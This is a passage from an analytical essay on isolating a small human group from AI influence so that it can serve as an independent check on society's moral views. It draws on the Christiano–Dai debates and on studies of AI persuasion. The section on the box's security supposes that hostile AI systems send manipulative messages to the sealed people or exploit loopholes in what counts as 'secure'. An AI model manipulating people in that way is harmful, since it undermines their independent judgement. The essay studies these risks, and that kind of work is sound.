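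Freezing could also spread through competition. Suppose an open-minded community loses 1% of its members each year to a closed one whose members cannot leave. After 50 years, the open community would have only about 60% of its original members, even if its ideas were better. Its leaders might then close it too. If all communities froze their values, they would struggle to reach the kind of bargain that Alice and Bob wanted, because none could be persuaded that it was wrong about anything important.

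Dai and Christiano disagreed about how much humanity could lose in such ways. Dai guessed that poor deliberation, including cases in which people adopt bad ideas and then have their AI systems lock them in, would destroy easily more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10% would be lost to failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. He thought the ability to lock in a bad view was the main cause of the first 10%, and called it one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He attributed only a small part of this risk to totalitarian governments. None of these figures is based on data.

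He was inclined to restrict some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible, and accepted that this was paternalistic. A law might, for example, invalidate any instruction to an AI that its owner could not cancel after ten years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could instead resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. People would then have to agree on what counts as genuine reflection, which is difficult for the same reason that drift is hard to recognise. Restrictions on binding commitments would also weaken promises that ought to last, such as a promise by two rivals that whoever wins will treat the loser fairly.

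## Which of these dangers isolation would stop

A seal can stop a danger only by closing the channel through which the danger reaches people. The table shows which dangers a seal would stop in this way if it worked perfectly.

| Danger | How it reaches people | What a seal does | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | Conversations with AI systems, or with people who repeat what those systems told them | Stops new persuasion of the group | Opinion outside still shifts, and members keep what they absorbed before entry |
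| Manipulation that looks like honest argument | Arguments in which neither the target nor the target's AI can find the mistake | Stops it without anyone having to recognise it | The group misses good arguments too, and the question put to it can be slanted |
| Epistemic capture | Shared sources, gatekeepers and feedback loops | Keeps later shared errors out of one body of judgement | The group can't check facts about a world it can't see |
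| Loss of independent judgement | People's own use of helpful AI | Keeps members in practice | Judgement outside still weakens, and members may come to think alike |
| Race pressure | The decisions of rivals | Nothing | All of it |
| Value lock-in | The decisions of whoever holds power | Nothing directly, but it preserves a second opinion | All of it, unless a decision stays open and someone is bound to ask |

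In the first four rows, the seal protects only the people inside it. Everyone else benefits only if they later use the group's judgement.

The seal's main advantage against manipulation is that it blocks every argument, so it needs no theory of good reasoning. The filters that Christiano and Dai discussed in 2021 had to separate arguments that deserved to convince someone from those that didn't. But the seal also keeps out information the group should hear. If digital minds appeared outside and described their lives, their testimony might rightly change people's views about how to treat them, and the group would not hear it.

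A sealed group could only partly counter epistemic capture. If every news source misreported a distant war, a group that received no news could not correct the mistake. It could help more with questions that depend little on recent events, such as whether a certain kind of punishment is cruel.

### Influence that members bring with them

Anyone who entered a sealed group now would probably have already used AI systems or spent years among people who had. How much this matters depends on how quickly AI's influence on them fades once contact ends.

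The influence of a single conversation fades fast. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that roughly 40% of the effect was left after a month. Changes in how people feel about others may fade even faster. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 American Democrats chatted with a bot for five minutes, some about how Republicans think about environmental policy and the rest about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made people much warmer towards them, but most of the difference had gone a week later, when 924 participants answered again. The researchers still put a 99% probability on some effect remaining.

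On this evidence, a year of isolation would probably undo most of the effect of a few conversations with AI on members' opinions. Years of daily use might leave a much larger effect after that year, but no experiment has measured this.

People also pick up habits of speech from AI without noticing. In a later version of their study of ChatGPT's vocabulary, Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to prefer certain words, such as "mug" to "cup". The players then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud, with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time.

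The same researchers tracked such words over several years in unscripted podcasts. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its expected level between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, then fell to about 15% below it. The fall coincided with the release of a new free model and with growing awareness that the word was a sign of AI text. Other words common in ChatGPT's writing, including "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common in the podcasts. People may have dropped the word they had learned to recognise as a sign of AI and kept the others. A sealed group would have nobody to point out which of its habits came from AI.

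Members could also pass these habits on. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) examines what people carry from work with an AI into later conversation with other people. Exposure to the AI's words made people 16% more likely to use them after the AI had gone, and the effect remained when the researchers left out remarks that mentioned the AI. Vocabulary is very different from moral judgement, but these results suggest that a member who had never used AI could still absorb some of its influence from the others.

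Dai raised a broader version of this problem in the comments on Christiano's 2021 essay *decoupling deliberation from competition*. He thought standards of reasoning had already declined, partly because of cable news and social media. Even people who shut new technology out of their deliberation would start with those lower standards, and might never recover from the decline.

A comparison between the group and the outside world therefore mostly measures what has changed since the group went in. Suppose AI has moved everyone's opinion on some question by 6 points when the seal closes, and then moves outside opinion by another 14. If members keep all of the earlier shift, the gap will be 14 points, although AI has moved outside opinion by 20. If they lose two thirds of the earlier shift, the gap will be 18.

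### Dai and Christiano on the people in the box

In Taylor's scenario, an AI keeps some people in a secure box for a century and then asks them what to do. Dai doubted that the people would be capable or patient enough, and that anyone could keep the box secure.

He granted that 10,000 of the smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth might give a reasonable answer after 100 years. This would depend on how well they could teach their abilities or pass them on to their children, since the original members would be dead by then. Christiano didn't see why the standard had to be so high. He thought even one person with a day to think would be good enough, and that more people with more time would do better. They only had to make some progress in becoming wiser while keeping their values, because they could then use their greater wisdom to make more.

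Dai answered that people might make progress on the easy problems and then meet harder ones they could not solve, with nobody else left alive to help. Christiano replied that this would require a particular level at which they could find no further way to improve themselves, and that they would run about the same risk anywhere else they might deliberate. The two talked past each other partly because Christiano had in mind steps such as safely enhancing human intelligence, while Dai had assumed that the box would not contain the industry to do this.

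Dai doubted that the people in the box would stay patient, given the enormous power they stood to gain. He asked what fraction of humanity would vote to go back in for another 100 years if the first 100 had not been enough to work out how to use that power safely. Christiano thought many people would agree if life in the box kept improving. The box could grow into something like a small city and later a small country, developing in whatever way its people thought best for settling what they wanted. Most of the obvious improvements in quality of life would not interfere with their thinking, so they would give up only modest ones.

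The argument about security was the most detailed. Dai expected other AI systems to attack the box, for instance by sending a manipulative message to the people inside. He said that attack is generally easier than defence and that an attacker has to succeed only once. Christiano replied that guarding the box should be no harder than guarding the AI's own hardware, and that if the walls held, the AI could choose not to relay any messages.

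Dai pointed out that an AI can protect itself in ways that a sealed group of humans cannot. It can copy itself and check the copies against each other, spread across different places and kinds of hardware, redesign its own software, and move through space under high acceleration to dodge attacks. Christiano answered that people would lack these defences only until someone could run human minds on computers. After that, he thought, people would add very little to what the AI had to defend, because they would be a small amount of information and wouldn't need to interact with the world. He concluded that the only extra risk worth discussing was the risk before then.

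Dai also worried about how the AI would understand the word "secure". Its understanding would have to cover a century of unforeseeable technologies, and an attacker might find a loophole that let a message in without counting as a breach. Christiano said that nobody had to define the word. The AI only needed to understand what it meant for the people in the box to control the resources, and he suspected that security was not the hardest part of understanding that.

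Christiano and Dai ended the discussion without agreeing. Christiano said he had hoped this example would be easier to agree about than his actual proposals, but no longer thought so. They had not settled how capable the people would have to be, whether an AI could understand "secure" well enough without a definition, or whether people with so much power within reach would keep waiting, though history might offer some evidence on the last question. Christiano said he had not yet seen a case that the box's temporary weakness would cause significant losses, and Dai gave no estimate of those losses.

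In the interval, the sealed group would be a reference point for a living world, which changes the balance of these arguments. The group's ability matters less, because people outside can weigh its answer against their own thinking. Its patience matters much less, because it has no great power to misuse. But security becomes a bigger problem. Christiano's replies assumed a trustworthy AI guard and a period of weakness that would end, whereas a group sealed during the interval would have no such guard and might remain weak for as long as it existed.

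### How a question can mislead the group

Refusing to relay messages to a sealed group is a simple defence, but it has to end if anyone wants to consult the group, because someone must send in a question. The people who write that question will have lived outside while the group was sealed.

Suppose people outside want to ask a sealed group whether AI systems should be able to own property. They could ask whether a system that cares for disabled people may own the equipment it needs, or whether companies may put assets beyond the reach of the courts by giving them to machines. Both questions could fairly describe the same law. People who had lived under that law would see what each question left out, but the group would not.

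After several decades, a sealed group would need a briefing, and it might then be unusually easy to mislead. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. The lead was 7.0 points for people a quarter of the way up the scale of knowledge and 5.4 points for those three quarters of the way up. A sealed group would know less about recent events than almost anyone in those experiments. Whoever wrote the briefing could mislead the group without lying, by drafting eight honest versions and sending the one most likely to produce the answer they wanted.

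The organisers could test for slanted wording by dividing the group at random and giving each half a different version. In a group of 40 whose individual answers typically varied by 10 points, the averages of the two halves would differ by about 3 points by chance. Only a difference of more than about 6 points would clearly show that the wording mattered. The test would also miss any slant that both versions shared.

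Instead, each opposing side could write its own briefing, as lawyers do at a trial. This works as long as people outside still disagree. But the group would be most useful on a question where AI had moved everyone in the same direction, and then there might be nobody left who could argue the other side well.

Members could avoid the problem of slanted questions by writing down what they valued and leaving others to apply it. But they could not foresee every new case, so someone outside would have to interpret what they wrote, and that person's judgement could be slanted too.

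### Why people might not believe the answer

Taylor's AI obeys the people in the box, but a group that advised a living society would have to convince people who might be happy with their changed views.

Suppose people outside are 90% sure that a practice is acceptable, and the group condemns it. How much this should change their view depends on how likely they think the group was to condemn the practice even if it is acceptable. Suppose they put that chance at 60%, because they see the group as old-fashioned, and the chance of condemnation if the practice is wrong at 80%. By Bayes' rule, their belief that the practice is wrong should then rise from 10% to only about 13%. If they thought the group would condemn an acceptable practice just 10% of the time, their belief that it is wrong should rise to about 47%.

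People will therefore take the group's answer more seriously if they believe the group could have answered differently. A group that had approved of several other new practices would deserve more attention when it condemned one. But AI persuasion could damage the group's reputation without reaching its members, by convincing outsiders that the members were cranks.

People might also never properly hear the answer if they relied on AI filters that treated unexpected moral claims as signs of manipulation, because the filters would probably flag it. A commenter on Christiano's 2021 essay feared a similar outcome, in which small communities of people who trust one another can still deliberate, but general mistrust stops them from sharing what they learn with the rest of the world.

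Even an obedient AI might not be able to follow the answer. Another participant in the discussion of Taylor's box pointed out that after 100 years the people inside might have developed new principles for making decisions. An AI whose designers didn't know these principles might be unable to represent them as instructions. Someone replied that an AI that tried to do whatever people currently wanted could let a better design replace it if they asked. That seems right, but its designers would have had to build it this way a century earlier.

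While most outsiders still distrusted their own future opinions, they could promise to act on the sealed group's answer, or at least to hold a vote on it. The promise would be useful only if they could not easily cancel it once their opinions had changed. But a promise to obey would bind them to the judgement of a few people who might be mistaken, so a promise to hold a vote seems safer.

### Races and open decisions

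Isolating a few dozen people would not ease the pressure on a company that fears a rival's upcoming release. A sealed group might even make matters slightly worse if it attracted unusually careful people, because fewer of them would be left in companies and governments to argue for delay. In the discussion of Taylor's box, Dai also noted that people left out would most likely put their resources into their own AI projects, so a project that served only the people in the box would start with a small share of the world's power. A group whose advice was open to everyone would give people less reason to back separate projects.

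Dai now leans more towards slowing everybody down. He says that without a long pause in AI development, perhaps lasting decades, people will probably fail to reduce one or more serious dangers to an acceptable level. His list includes manipulation, the concentration of power, and the mistreatment of AI systems that may be conscious. A sealed group would do little about the last two. A pause of that length would need far more cooperation than a sealed group would.

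The group's value against lock-in depends on timing. Suppose a decision, such as how to divide the resources of space, has a 2% chance each year of becoming irreversible. The chance that it is still open is about 55% after 30 years and 13% after 100. At 5% a year, those chances fall to about 21% and below 1%. More years of thought may improve the group's answer, but they also make it more likely to arrive too late. *AGI and Lock-in* describes institutions that could keep pursuing the same values for millions of years, so a group that answers late might never get another chance to influence the decision.

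Keeping a decision open is not enough if leaders can choose whether to consult the group, because they would tend to consult it only when they expected its support. A treaty could prevent this by keeping the division of space provisional until the group had given its view. Most of the protection against lock-in would then come from the treaty, which would help even if the signatories planned to consult an ordinary assembly instead.

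Isolation can also cause lock-in. One forum essay imagines a religious congregation that uses AI to screen its messages, teach its children and write novels that suit its beliefs. If its elders no longer died of old age, it could hold the same views for a thousand years. Its members might be sincere and content, and their isolation would be working as they intended. A sealed group could become locked in the same way if its members came to care more about protecting their views than about answering questions.

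### The costs of thinking apart

In his 2021 essay, Christiano suggested separation as one way to stop people from manipulating each other while they work out what they want. Alice and Bob, for example, could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time. They might still deal with each other, but they could not genuinely learn from each other.

When they meet again, either may have decided during the separation to treat the other as an opponent, and neither can easily tell whether the other has. Christiano thought that if either had, they might find it very hard to negotiate in good faith until technology had advanced about as far as it can go.

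Christiano offered two remedies, which he called exotic. Alice and Bob could share what had happened to them while apart, or each could join a new community built for the purpose, whose origins both trusted. A small sealed group could perhaps use the first remedy by keeping full records of its discussions. The outside world could not do the same, because nobody could record or read everything that had influenced billions of people. Outsiders might therefore have good reason to trust the group while the group had much less reason to trust them. He also suggested that people agree early on not to manipulate each other or race ahead, before suspicion grows.

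Separating a group from competition also removes a penalty for some kinds of bad reasoning. Christiano gave three examples. Alice never thinks about what her resources are for. Bob's community constantly makes mistakes about facts and reaches insane conclusions about what to do. Charlie is so careless that he will eventually build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Normally all three would lose influence to people who managed better, but under perfect protection they would keep everything they had. Similarly, a sealed group with foolish beliefs about ethics is still provided for, unlike an engineering firm, which soon loses its customers if it has false beliefs about bridges.

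Dai suggested that human deliberation might have come as far as it has only because of competition. On his account, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely by conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest and raise their living standards. Beliefs also serve as social signals, so standards of reasoning can change at random, as fashions in clothing do, and he saw nothing to correct this drift without competition. He also asked what would motivate people to think carefully once AI had taken over their struggle for status and wealth, since much of their thinking now serves that struggle.

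Christiano saw little evidence that societies slide back permanently. He noted that threats of violence and insecure property seem essential to many of the cases where reasoning gets much worse, and a secure, comfortable community would have neither. He expected humanity to lose 10% of the future's value through avoidable failures and guessed that competitive discipline might halve that loss, but he doubted that it would help with most of the harder failures. On these guesses, competitive discipline is worth about 5% of the future's value. Losing it would matter less for a group that only gives advice, because people outside can reject a foolish answer.

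As a remedy, Christiano suggested that careful deliberators look for choices that would make them lose in open competition, and then ask whether they still endorse those choices. For example, a group about to stop teaching statistics could ask whether a rival that kept teaching it would make better predictions. He also considered temporary restrictions that would end once people had shown reasonable competence, and keeping some harmless forms of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live.

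Sealed groups could compete harmlessly if members were free to move to whichever group they thought was reasoning best. A badly run group would then lose people and have a reason to improve. But those who moved would take their old group's ideas with them, so the groups would become more likely to make the same errors, and their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.
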